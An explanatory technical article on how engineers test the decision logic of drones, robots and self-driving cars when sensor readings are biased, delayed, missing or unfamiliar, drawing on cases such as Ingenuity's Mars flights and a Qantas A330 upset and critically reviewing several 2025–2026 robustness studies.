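# Testing how AI agents on edge devices decide when their sensor inputs are wrong or unfamiliar

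## Agents on edge devices and what a robustness test checks

Self-driving cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and industrial controllers all read sensors, choose an action, carry it out and then read the sensors again. Engineers call a system that repeats this cycle an agent. If the computer that chooses the action is in the machine or right beside it, that computer is an edge device, and it can use only the processing power, memory and electricity that the machine carries.

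Robustness testing checks what such an agent does when its sensor readings are wrong, late, missing or unlike anything its designers planned for. The IEEE's 1990 glossary of software engineering terms defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Testing against that definition requires first listing the inputs and conditions and deciding what "correctly" means when the sensor data no longer describe the surroundings.

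### From sensor to actuator

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, has a simple control loop. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation. A driver, the software that reads this one sensor, typically samples it 1,000 times a second, integrates the samples and publishes a result 250 times a second on a message bus that all modules share. In the filtering and fusion step, an estimator combines readings from several sensors into a single estimate of the vehicle's state, such as its position and attitude. A controller compares this estimate with the desired state and computes a correction. A mixer turns a command such as "turn right" into commands for individual motors, the drone moves, and the sensors measure the result. Most modules wait for new messages before they run, so a slow driver can delay all the modules that depend on its data.

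Many of the failures discussed below involve fusion. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how Ingenuity, the small helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024, tracked its own motion. Its software integrated IMU readings to estimate position, velocity and attitude, and adjusted the controls 500 times a second. Small IMU errors accumulate, so the software also used images from a downward-looking camera, which took 30 a second. For each image, it read the timestamp, predicted where known surface features should appear at that moment, and used the difference between their predicted and observed positions to correct the estimate.

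The part of the software that picks the action therefore rarely receives a raw reading. A filter may have already removed a bad sample or spread its effect over the next several estimates, so testers treat everything between the sensor data and the chosen action as one unit, called the decision logic.

### Forms of decision logic

The oldest form is the state machine, a fixed list of modes with rules for moving between them. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a typical one. If a multicopter in autonomous flight loses a usable position estimate, PX4 first tries to return home, which requires a valid global position. If it can't, it lands, which requires a local position estimate. If it has no position estimate at all, it descends. An engineer can list and test every branch of such a machine.

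A planner computes a path or a sequence of actions from a map and a goal. PX4's return mode includes one, which routes the drone around forbidden areas. The planner's output varies with the map and the starting point, so nobody can list every possible route in advance.

A learned policy is a function from observations to actions that is trained on data instead of written by hand as rules. *CT-VAM* (2026), for example, is a neural network that takes camera images and a robot arm's own state and produces a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. It runs entirely on an Orin NX, from Nvidia's Jetson family of small computers for robots. A vision-language-action (VLA) model also takes a written instruction, so one network can attempt many tasks. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) uses a VLA model on drones. On a Jetson AGX Orin, it takes 50.65 milliseconds to produce a single guidance action and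 about 165 milliseconds to produce a three-sentence description of the scene, so it runs the descriptions in the background at a separate rate. Neither kind of network has branches that a tester could check one by one, so the tester can only try inputs and observe the resulting behavior.

Many machines combine several of these forms. A learned policy may choose the movement, a conventional controller may execute it, and a state machine may take over when something goes wrong.

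### What running on an edge device changes

Limited power means slower decisions, and the reason is often memory. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates the shortest possible time for one decision as

T = Σ max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth),

summed over the blocks of the model. Each block takes as long as its arithmetic or its memory traffic, whichever is slower. The sum comes to 108 milliseconds on a 575-watt desktop graphics card and 340 on a 130-watt Jetson AGX Thor. The study rates the Thor's arithmetic as slightly faster than the desktop card's, but its memory delivers 273 gigabytes a second against 1,792. Both results are lower bounds. The measured median on the desktop machine was 225 milliseconds, about twice the theoretical value, so the Thor would probably miss its own bound as well. For a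 smaller model named π0, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) arrives at 19 decisions a second on the Thor, which is below the frame rate of most cameras.

A control loop also has deadlines, and a good command becomes wrong if it arrives too late. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLA models in 19 configurations on the Thor without optional speed-ups. One call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. They compared these times with the needs of a simulated robot that executes an action every 50 milliseconds. Ten of the 19 configurations kept up, meaning that the call time divided by the number of actions per call stayed below 50 milliseconds. This measures how fast a model supplies actions, but it is a poor measure of reaction time. One of the models, π0.5, produces 50 actions per call, and in this set-up the robot executes all of them before it calls the model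 again. The robot therefore moves for 2.5 seconds based on one observation, and an obstacle or sensor fault that appears just after that observation doesn't affect the model until the next one.

Engineers often meet response-time deadlines by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which alters the model slightly. In two models that Xu and colleagues optimised, 8-bit weights left the actions almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 to the 16-bit version), but with 4-bit weights the similarity fell as low as 0.93. Tests of the original model on a workstation therefore do not fully cover the compressed version on the robot.

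The agent also can't count on help from elsewhere, because radio links drop out and some camera images are too private to send to a server. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity is an extreme case. *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reports that its last flight lasted 32 seconds. The JPL team regained contact the next day and saw the broken rotor blades in images that arrived six days after the flight.

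### Four kinds of anomalous input

"Anomalous input" covers several problems that need different defences. Three real flights supply an example of each.

An invalid value comes with evidence that something is wrong, such as an error flag or a number outside the physically possible range. On 7 October 2008, one of the three air data inertial reference units on a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending wrong values to the flight computers. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit flagged its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid. A receiving computer can reject data flagged this way.

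A corrupted value is wrong but looks usable. The same unit on the same flight sent spikes in its air data, including angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and marked them as valid. The investigators concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the label of one parameter to the value of another. A computer can detect such an error only by comparing the value with something else, such as a second sensor or the previous reading.

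Late or missing data can do harm even when every reading is accurate. About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's sixth flight, a glitch in the camera pipeline dropped one image, and every later image had the wrong timestamp. The software compared each image with a prediction for the wrong moment and kept correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

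The remaining kind is a correct reading of an unfamiliar scene. Ingenuity's engineers designed its camera navigation for flat, pebbly ground. On its 72nd and last flight, the helicopter was over steep sand ripples with few visible features, and about 20 seconds after take-off the software could no longer find enough features to track. JPL considers this the most likely cause of the crash, though other scenarios also fit the data. Checking the camera for faults would not have helped, because it was working. For learned models, engineers call a valid reading of a situation unlike the training data an out-of-distribution input. Ingenuity's case shows that hand-designed software can have the same problem.

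### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers use three terms from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, to describe how a problem spreads. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) summarises their definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault.

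Every step of the chain occurred on the Qantas flight. The fault was in the reference unit's processor, and the error was an angle-of-attack value far from the true one. Airbus had anticipated errors of this kind. The flight computers compared three independent values and normally averaged two of them. If one of those two departed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well except when one unit produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. That happened on this flight, and the computers commanded the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

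An error does not have to end in failure. Despite an error on its sixth flight, Ingenuity landed within about five metres of the intended spot. NASA attributes this to a control system that had enough margin to tolerate timing errors, and to an earlier decision to ignore camera images during the last part of the descent.

The ISO terms fit some anomalous inputs badly. Fog, for example, is not a camera malfunction. Hazards like it fall under a different standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but not well enough for the situation. Possenti and colleagues follow common practice in perception research and use "fault" for both malfunctions and conditions like fog. This wider sense is more convenient for building tests, because a tester has to reproduce the bad image whichever standard covers its cause.

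### Accuracy, predictability and correctness

Developers usually report a model's accuracy on clean data similar to its training set. *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (Pasandideh and Rettberg, 2026) tested a small lane-following network on camera images after a generative model added fog, rain, darkness and similar faults. On clean images the network had an R² of about 0.85 (1 would be perfect). In the worst fog scenario, R² fell to 0.755 and the typical error, measured as root mean square, rose by 99%, so the loss looks mild or serious depending on which measure is reported.

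The clean and faulted figures are also inconsistent with each other. R² equals one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true positions, and doubling the error quadruples its square. On the same images, R² would have dropped to about 0.40. The two figures must therefore come from different sets of images or different ways of computing the error, so the 99% does not compare like with like. The experiment, which the two researchers describe as preliminary, supports the modest claim that a network's score on clean images does not show how well it handles fog. It does not show whether the robot would have left its lane, because the network judged single images and did not steer the robot.

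Predictability is another separate property. PX4's failsafe rules are highly predictable. Its *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* runs the vehicle's own code in a web browser, so anyone can set the conditions and see the resulting action. One rule sends a drone home when its remaining battery time falls to the time needed for the return. If the battery supplies no estimate of remaining time, the rule never triggers and PX4 gives no warning. A test that checks only for consistent behaviour would pass this drone because it behaves the same way on every flight, even though that behaviour may be wrong on a long flight.

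### Levels of testing

In an open-loop test, engineers replay recorded inputs, alter some of them and examine the output. The test costs little, is exactly repeatable and is enough to find some faults. For example, feeding the A330's flight computers angle-of-attack data with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have exposed the faulty command on the ground.

Replaying recorded images would have revealed much less about Ingenuity's sixth flight, because the images stay the same however the software responds. During that flight, a false correction tilted the helicopter, the tilt changed the camera's next images, and the software made another false correction. To reproduce the resulting swinging, engineers need a closed-loop test, in which the agent's actions change what it senses next. They usually start with software-in-the-loop simulation, running both the agent's code and a simulated vehicle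 on a desktop computer.

A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test runs the same loop with the real on-board computer. *Hardware in the Loop*, from the documentation of Paparazzi UAV, another open-source autopilot, calls it the closest thing to flying without flying. But in the set-up that PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* describes, no real sensors start, and core modules bypass some of their normal functions. That page concludes that the desktop simulation executes more of the standard code, whereas PX4's *Hardware Simulation* says that tests on the flight controller exercise more of the flight code and expose problems that don't appear on a desktop. The two pages may be referring to different parts of the software. Either way, testers should find out what a given simulation skips. PX4's *Simulate Failsafes* notes that the desktop version disables some failsafes by default, so a test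 that leaves them off misses part of the drone's fallback behaviour.

Field tests use real sensors in real surroundings, and they are the only way to check whether the simulations were right. But rare faults may not occur during a test. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) knew of only one occasion in more than 28 million flight hours when the A330 and A340 design had allowed data spikes to cause a pitch-down command.

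### The parts of a test

Fault injection means introducing a fault on purpose. It starts with a fault model, a precise description of how to alter the input. To find the weakness behind Ingenuity's sixth flight while the helicopter was still on Earth, engineers could have used this fault model: at time t the camera pipeline drops one image, and every later timestamp is wrong by d milliseconds until touchdown.

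They would then have needed an oracle, the procedure that decides whether a run was acceptable. The sixth flight fails if the tilt limit is 20 degrees. It passes if the only requirement is to land within ten metres of the target, with about five metres to spare. Those five metres are its robustness margin, which is positive when a run meets its requirement and negative when it does not.

The values of t and d allow far more combinations than anyone can run, so engineers need a method for choosing the ones most likely to cause trouble. They can use a shrinking margin to guide the search. Poorly chosen tests can miss a fault. For example, a tester who injected only single spikes into the A330's computers would have found nothing wrong.

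The engineers also have to specify the system under test, which could be the navigation filter alone on a workstation or the complete flight software on the flight computer with its fallbacks switched on. Their evidence is a record of which faults they injected, into which version, on what hardware, how many runs they made, and what the margins were. Without those details, nobody can judge how far the passing results extend to untested faults.

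## Modelling faulty and unfamiliar sensor inputs

Testers cannot put a cracked lens or an ageing laser into a test suite, so they write a rule that turns good data into the data the defect would produce. The rule must give the same result every time they run it, and it must specify which sensor the fault affects, how the readings change, how severe the change is, when it starts and how long it lasts.

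### Six basic faults

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall at one metre per second and measures its distance from the wall ten times a second. Let xₖ be the correct reading at step k and yₖ the value that reaches the software. A fault starts at step s and lasts for n readings. Outside that interval, yₖ = xₖ. In the table, s = 3 and n = 4. Steps are numbered from 0, so the first three readings and the last one are correct in every row.

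| Fault | Value delivered during the fault | Severity | Readings at steps 0 to 7 (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | xₖ | | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7, 4.6, 4.5, 4.4, 4.3 |
| Bias | xₖ + b | b = 0.5 m | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 5.2, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9, 4.3 |
| Drift | xₖ + r(k − s + 1) | r = 0.2 m per reading | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 4.3 |
| Added noise | xₖ + eₖ, with eₖ random, mean 0 and standard deviation σ | σ = 0.2 m | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.8, 4.3, 4.7, 4.4, 4.3 |
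| Stuck value | the last good reading, xₛ₋₁ | duration only | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8, 4.3 |
| Dropout | nothing, with probability p for each reading | p = 1 | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, –, –, –, –, 4.3 |
| Delay | xₖ₋d | d = 2 readings | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7, 4.6, 4.3 |

Suppose the robot brakes at the first reading of 4.5 metres or less. With correct data, it brakes at step 5. With noisy readings, it brakes one step early. With bias, drift, a stuck value or a delay, it brakes at step 7, two readings late, so the four faults look equally bad on this test. Their effects would differ if the faults never ended. The robot would still brake at step 7 with delayed readings, but with biased readings it would brake at step 10, half a metre too close to the wall. With drifting or stuck readings, it would never brake. The effect of a dropout depends on the code. If the code keeps using the last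 value it received, the dropout becomes a stuck value.

The sign of the fault also matters, since a bias of −0.5 metres makes the robot stop early, which is a nuisance but doesn't damage anything. A drift of 0.1 metres per reading exactly cancels the robot's approach and produces the same numbers as the stuck value, so testers also have to run the robot at another speed to tell the two faults apart.

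Noise is repeatable only if the tester records the seed of the random number generator. For a delay, the fault model must specify the timestamp on the late reading, because an estimator can correct for an old reading that carries its true time of measurement but not for one with a false time. False timestamps were the problem on Ingenuity's sixth flight.

### Origins, severities and bursts

Formulas like these suit a sensor that produces one number at a time. Cameras produce images, and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, produces a cloud of points. Possenti and colleagues wrote 94 fault-injection routines for cameras, LiDAR and radar, and sorted them by the origin of the fault.

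| Origin | Example | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | dead pixels, an ageing laser | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | fog, glare, dirt on the window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | a sensor knocked out of alignment | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | lost packets, a crashed driver | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | a cracked lens that lets in moisture | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

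"Software" here means the code inside the sensor or its driver, not the neural network that interprets the data. The counts don't measure how often each part breaks. Radar has only three hardware routines partly because researchers have documented fewer of its hardware faults.

Each routine reproduces a symptom. For example, an ageing laser emits less light, so the LiDAR detects fewer distant objects. A routine can reproduce this by deleting distant points, without simulating the laser. Most routines have four severity levels (mild, moderate, severe and extreme), but those for all-or-nothing faults, such as a crashed driver, have no levels.

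Physical equations set the scale for a few faults. The LiDAR fog routine multiplies the strength of each return by exp(−2σr), where r is the distance to the object and σ is the rate at which fog weakens light (not the σ in the noise formula). The 2 accounts for the light's trip out and back. The routine also deletes every point beyond the visibility V = 3.912/σ, the distance at which contrast falls to 2%. With σ = 0.02 per metre, for example, a return from 50 metres keeps about 14% of its strength, and V is 196 metres. Possenti and colleagues use these equations only to rank severities and make no claim about the range of a real LiDAR in fog.

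Most of the other settings grow with severity, but nobody has yet calibrated any of them against degraded sensors. A tester therefore can't conclude that glare is more dangerous on the road than rain because a network copes with severe rain and fails in moderate glare. Even for the same fault, a severity label can mean different things for different sensors. The delay routine holds data back by 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames. The camera and LiDAR in the test data produce ten frames a second and the radar four, so an extreme delay of 8 frames lasts 0.8 seconds for the camera and LiDAR and 2 seconds for the radar. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 11 metres in 0.8 seconds and 28 metres in 2 seconds.

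The toolkit schedules faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. A tester can list the bursts in a file or have the program draw them at random until a chosen share of the frames is faulty. For gradual defects such as an ageing laser, random bursts can worsen from mild to extreme. A crack keeps the same shape throughout its burst, while a passing disturbance gets a new pattern in every frame. The program records the fault, severity and seeds for each frame so that anyone can recreate the frame.

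Besides making a run repeatable, the seed determines where the random pattern falls, which changes how much effect it has. For some of their illustrations, Possenti and colleagues therefore tried 100 seeds and picked the one with the most visible effect. A dirt patch that is harmless over empty sky is dangerous when it hides a pedestrian, so each severity level needs more than one run, each with a different seed.

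The toolkit leaves out inertial sensors, satellite positioning and ultrasonic rangefinders, which many drones and small robots depend on. These sensors mostly produce short lists of numbers, so the six basic formulas cover much of what is missing.

### Frozen, empty and combined data

The toolkit repeats the last good image when a camera's driver crashes and outputs an empty point cloud when a LiDAR's driver crashes. The same defect therefore causes different problems for the downstream software.

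A frozen image looks normal because it has the right size and brightness, but it shows a pedestrian where the pedestrian was when the fault began. To detect the fault, the software has to compare the image with earlier ones or check its timestamp. An empty point cloud is easy to recognise by counting the points, but a planner that treats missing points as free space will plan as if the road were clear. In a dropout, no message arrives, so a simple timeout can catch it. The same timeout misses the other two faults if the messages keep arriving on schedule. A system that passes a test for one of these faults may therefore fail tests for the other two.

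Two faults that a system tolerates separately can also make it fail when they occur together. If the warehouse robot had a second rangefinder, its software might steer by the first, stop if the two readings differed by more than 0.3 metres, and carry on with the remaining sensor if either dropped out. A bias of 0.5 metres in the first sensor would stop the robot, as it should, and a dropout of the second would be harmless. If both happened at once, the robot would keep driving on the biased reading because it would have no second reading to compare it with.

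Possenti and colleagues argue that methods for combining sensors often assume independent faults, and that a combination of faults may resemble ordinary clutter and go unnoticed by detectors built for single faults. Their toolkit includes nine ready-made fault combinations but otherwise injects at most one fault per frame and treats each sensor separately. Its 85 single-fault routines form 3,570 pairs, too many to test thoroughly at every severity and starting time. Testers can narrow the choice by pairing faults that share a cause, as the testing tool FADE does with faults produced by the same weather condition.

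### Where to inject the fault

A tester can change the raw signal inside the sensor, the message the sensor's driver sends to the rest of the software, or the list of objects the perception software passes to the planner. Changes made later in this sequence test less of the system.

Injecting faults into the raw signal tests every stage of processing, including the sensor's own. It requires either a specialised simulator or access to the sensor's processing, which manufacturers usually keep private, and the result applies to one model of sensor. Possenti and colleagues instead inject faults into the message the sensor sends. Their routines alter finished images, point clouds and radar scans, so they work on recordings from many vehicles once someone writes a program to load the data. However, their software faults only imitate the symptoms of a bug, because the test never runs the code that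 would contain it.

The same fault can also differ in size between the sensor's raw samples and the driver's messages. In PX4, each message from the inertial sensor's driver typically combines four samples. If the driver averages them, a spike of 8 m/s² in one raw sample adds only 2 m/s² to the message. A tester who adds the full 8 m/s² to the message therefore simulates a fault four times as large.

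*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes injecting faults at the third point, the planner's input, regardless of their cause. It calls any false picture of the surroundings a hallucination, whether it comes from a dirty lens, a bad cable or a poorly trained network. The same test therefore works for any combination of sensors. It can show what the planner would do if the perception software missed a car, but not whether a given fog would cause the miss.

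### An experiment at the planner's input

Nascimento and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights. Five cars with the right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h. The planner predicts when the junction will be free, picks a gap and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. The researchers included ordinary sensor error in every run and added one of six hallucinations in about half.

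The injected runs covered 20 settings, each at five probabilities between 1% and 50%. The program decided at random whether to inject a fault, in every control cycle for "intermittent" faults and once at the start of the run for "permanent" ones. This gave 200 conditions with about 50 runs each. After discarding invalid runs, the team had 9,661 with injection and 8,695 without.

The table gives the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one) as a multiple of the odds in uninjected runs.

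| Hallucination | What the planner receives | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | one of the first three crossing cars is absent | 5.20 |
| Blind region | all cars in a sector 40° to 60° wide are absent | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| Phantom | a car that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | data 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | distances multiplied by a random factor from 0 to 2 | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

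Collisions were rare without injection, at roughly one run in a hundred, so even the fivefold odds mean something like one run in twenty.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Rotating positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but a delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference. When the missed or phantom car was the third in line, collisions were rarer than in normal runs. Nascimento and colleagues attribute most of these asymmetries to the layout and traffic of this one junction. On a street with traffic from the right, rotation to the left might well be the dangerous one.

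The researchers also report that injection cut the average minimum distance to the nearest car from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, and that permanent faults cut it by 1.73 metres. The second figure can't be right if the experiment ran as described. Averaged over the five probabilities, a permanent fault was active in only about 18% of its runs. To lower the overall average by 1.73 metres, it would have had to cut the distance by about 9.5 metres whenever it was active, which is more than the original 8.62 metres. The reduction at a probability of 1% is also oddly large, at 1.62 metres compared with 1.77 metres at 50%. Something besides the hallucinations probably differed between the two groups of runs.

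The collision figures pass the same check. For permanent faults, the odds of a collision were 3.86 times normal. That would require a collision in roughly a sixth to a fifth of the runs with an active fault, which is plausible. But if the two groups did differ in some other way, every comparison with the uninjected runs is open to doubt. Comparisons among the injected runs are more reliable. The odds of a collision at 50% probability were about 13 times those at 1%, so frequent hallucinations do seem to cause crashes in this simulation. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies count how often each fault was actually active.

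The six categories should carry over to any machine whose planner works from a list of objects, such as a drone that avoids masts or a robot that avoids shelves. The researchers also expect them to work for end-to-end policies, but that is less clear. Such a policy turns camera images directly into movements, so it has no object list to alter, and the tester would have to change the images instead.

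### Faults written and drawn by generative models

Testers who write faults by hand have to think of each one first. Pasandideh and Rettberg, who tested a small lane-following network in artificial fog, left much of that work to generative models. A language model wrote about 10,000 descriptions of camera problems, from rain on the lens to an overheated sensor. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then redrew real photographs to match them. The language model also set the denoising strength, which controls how much the generator changes the original picture. A third model scored how well each picture matched its description, and the researchers discarded poor matches. They started with 796 photographs taken by a small wheeled robot, ended up with 350,751 images, and evaluated the lane-following network on 460 scenarios.

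The robot's onboard computer is too small to run any of these generative models, so they ran in advance on larger machines. The robot can look up their results in a table as it drives. The table helps only if the robot has already identified which condition it is in, and recognising an unfamiliar condition may be the harder part of the problem.

On the original images, the network's root-mean-square error (RMSE) was about 0.105, in units where the image is scaled to a fixed range. In the fog, rain and low-light scenarios that the researchers report in detail, it was between 0.180 and 0.209. They attribute the increase to the faults, but the pattern suggests another cause. If fog and rain caused most of the increase, the error should be close to the clean result in mild cases and far from it in severe ones. But the smallest increase was 0.075, and the largest, which was only 0.029 more, occurred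 in a scenario labelled "slight" fog.

Redrawing may itself have caused much of the increase. This kind of image generator adds noise to a compressed version of the photograph and then reconstructs it, which can shift or blur the lane markings even when the description calls for only a trace of fog. The correct answer stored with the image is not changed to match. The score for matching text and picture does not reflect whether the lane has moved, because it measures only whether the picture looks foggy.

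Sending clean photographs through the same generator, at the same strengths and with a description of a clear scene, would test whether weather caused the increase in error. If the error on those images were 0.17, weather would account for at most 0.04 of the increase. If it stayed near 0.105, the researchers' explanation would hold. Pasandideh and Rettberg do not describe such a control.

Like the mismatch with the R² values, the clean results suggest that the clean and faulted errors are not comparable. On clean images, the average distance between predicted and true points was 0.125. An average distance can't exceed the RMSE of the same distances, so the clean RMSE of 0.105 must measure something else, most likely the error per coordinate. Converted to a distance, it would be about 0.148. If the faulted figures are distances, the error rises by 21% in the mildest case and 41% in the worst,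 compared with the reported 99% for the worst case. This would also explain most of the mismatch with R².

Comparisons between faulted scenarios partly avoid both problems, because the generator redrew all of those images and the researchers scored them the same way. The share of predictions within 0.10 of the correct point fell from 44.5% in the mildest fog scenario to 31% in the worst. This is reasonable evidence that some generated scenes are harder than others, but it is unknown how much harder they are than a real foggy track.

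### How well synthetic faults predict real ones

Testers use artificial weather because they cannot schedule real weather such as fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) also describes public recordings of real fog as rare and limited in scale.

There are two main kinds of artificial fog. Corruption benchmarks, which apply a fixed set of distortions to standard test images, add fog as an image filter. Physical simulations make the fog depend on distance, so a far-off car fades more than a near one. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that severity means different things in the two approaches.

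*RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a robustness benchmark for vision-language models that drive, simulates fog with image editing for the camera and a physical model for the LiDAR. At its easy, medium and hard levels, the camera image gets a grey mask of 10%, 30% and 50%, while a parameter of the LiDAR model is set to 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. If that parameter is the σ of the fog formula, as its size suggests, the visibilities are roughly 780, 200 and 65 metres. The grey masks are not calibrated to these visibilities, so when both sensors are tested together, the camera and the LiDAR may effectively be in different fogs. A system that cross-checks them could then fail because of a mismatch that would never occur on a road. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses three calibrated fog densities for both sensors, but still advises checking any result against real measurements.

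Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, measured how well models' performance under artificial corruptions predicts their performance under real ones. They used a range of models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, all trained on the same street photographs. They scored each model on those scenes with 15 artificial corruptions at medium severity, and again on real photographs from similar places at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

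| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Differences in how models perform in artificial snow account for about 75% of the differences in how they perform in real snow (the square of the correlation), but the figure for fog is only 12%. Performance on images with a picture of frost pasted over them predicted performance in real fog better than performance on the fog filter did. The artificial snow also looked unlike real snow, yet it predicted performance well, so how realistic an effect looks to a person is evidently a poor guide to its predictive value.

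These figures can be used to choose between models but not to predict how often a model will fail, because the correlation would be the same if every score in real snow were 20 points lower. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall average that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions, but their own result for fog is a good reason to keep doing it. Their models also only labelled images of streets and did not steer anything, so the figures are weak evidence of how a drone looking down at a field or a robot indoors would perform.

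In earlier work on image classifiers, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) also found that some types of synthetic corruption predicted real performance better than others, with blur and brightness among the more predictive. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) showed that some selections of corruptions predict real performance much better than others. A tester can therefore improve a benchmark by checking which corruptions best predict performance on real data, but this requires some real data.

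### Unfamiliar scenes

All the methods so far damage a good recording or a correct simulated reading. An out-of-distribution scene is not a damaged version of anything in the recordings. For example, adding noise or delay to pictures of pebbly ground would not have produced the sand ripples under Ingenuity's last flight.

Some cases are on the border between faulty and unfamiliar inputs. Nascimento and colleagues describe a car whose rear camera filmed an insect on its lens. The camera worked, but the software that stitches several images into a view from above drew a giant fly that seemed to block the surroundings. A list of faults might include "object on lens" but would probably not include this result.

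Testers can't cover every possible scene, so they have to sample. They can collect recordings from places and weather that the training data lacked. Agnihotri and colleagues, for example, used real photographs to test models trained on other street scenes. In a simulator, testers can change the ground, the lighting or the objects. They can also leave one kind of object out of the training data and see what the agent does when it appears. Each method gives evidence about the sampled scenes and similar ones, but "similar" is hard to define for a neural network.

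Injecting errors into the planner's input partly solves the problem. There are endless kinds of strange objects, but if the planner works from an object list, they can make that list wrong in far fewer ways: an object can be missing, in the wrong place, late, wrongly labelled or not real. Testers can inject these errors without knowing their causes. They still won't know how often an unfamiliar scene produces each error, which they need to estimate the risk.

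### Spoofed signals as worst-case faults

An attacker can send false signals to a sensor, for instance a fake satellite position or laser pulses that create points in a LiDAR's data. Research on such attacks, which Nascimento and colleagues review briefly, shows that different methods lead to the same few results: false objects, missing objects and objects in the wrong place. The fault models above can therefore represent these attacks. Wear and weather produce some faults more often than others, so a tester can draw their severities and starting times at random. An attacker will instead choose the worst combination available, however unlikely it would be as an accident.

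The test then has to look for the largest harm within a stated limit on what the attacker can change. For the warehouse robot with two rangefinders, suppose an attacker can influence only the first. Any bias above 0.3 metres stops the robot, because the two readings disagree. The worst unnoticed bias therefore makes the wall seem 0.3 metres farther away, so the robot brakes 0.3 metres too late. If the robot can still stop in time with that much less room, it withstands every constant bias the attacker could add to that sensor. The result does not cover an attacker who can influence both rangefinders.

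## Specifying the right decision when the inputs are wrong

Whether a robot "can still stop in time" depends on how its engineers define "in time". A simulator can record everything the robot did, but testers can't tell good runs from bad ones without a written statement of what the robot should do when its readings are wrong.

The easiest rule to write is that the agent should act as it would have acted on clean data. This works for small faults. If a few pixels of a delivery robot's camera die, the robot should steer as before. But if the whole camera goes black, the robot should stop, even if it would have kept driving on clean data. The rule would count that stop as a failure. It would also pass a robot that hits the same wall whether its images are clean or faulty.

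### What a requirement contains

A better requirement specifies the condition that triggers it, the actions the agent may then take, a time limit and a safe state. For the warehouse robot, engineers could specify that if the rangefinder delivers no new reading for 0.2 seconds, the robot may only brake in a straight line. It must then stop within another second, at least 0.3 metres from any obstacle, and wait for an operator.

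The safe state depends on the machine. A drone can't safely switch off its motors in mid-air, so PX4 makes it return, land or descend instead. An aircraft engine has to keep running, so its controller must work even with a bad sensor.

In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) worked with an aerospace company that supplied 14 English requirements for an engine controller. One was that the controller must meet its control objectives under sensor faults while tracking pilot commands. The researchers rewrote all 14 in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool. Each sentence has fixed fields for the operating mode, condition, component, timing and response, and FRET turns it into a logical formula.

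The first translation turned "sensor faults" into a single true-or-false variable, which showed that the requirement didn't define the term. The company's test cases defined a fault as a sensor value that deviates from its nominal value by up to R%, or a sensor that returns no value. Over ten months of meetings, the researchers also learned that "control objectives" meant only settling time, overshoot and steady-state error, and that the English sentence had left out when the requirement starts and stops applying. They added 28 more detailed requirements, for a total of 42.

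Even then, the two test cases for this requirement don't cover a reading that is wrong by more than R% but still arrives, like the angle-of-attack spikes on the Qantas A330.

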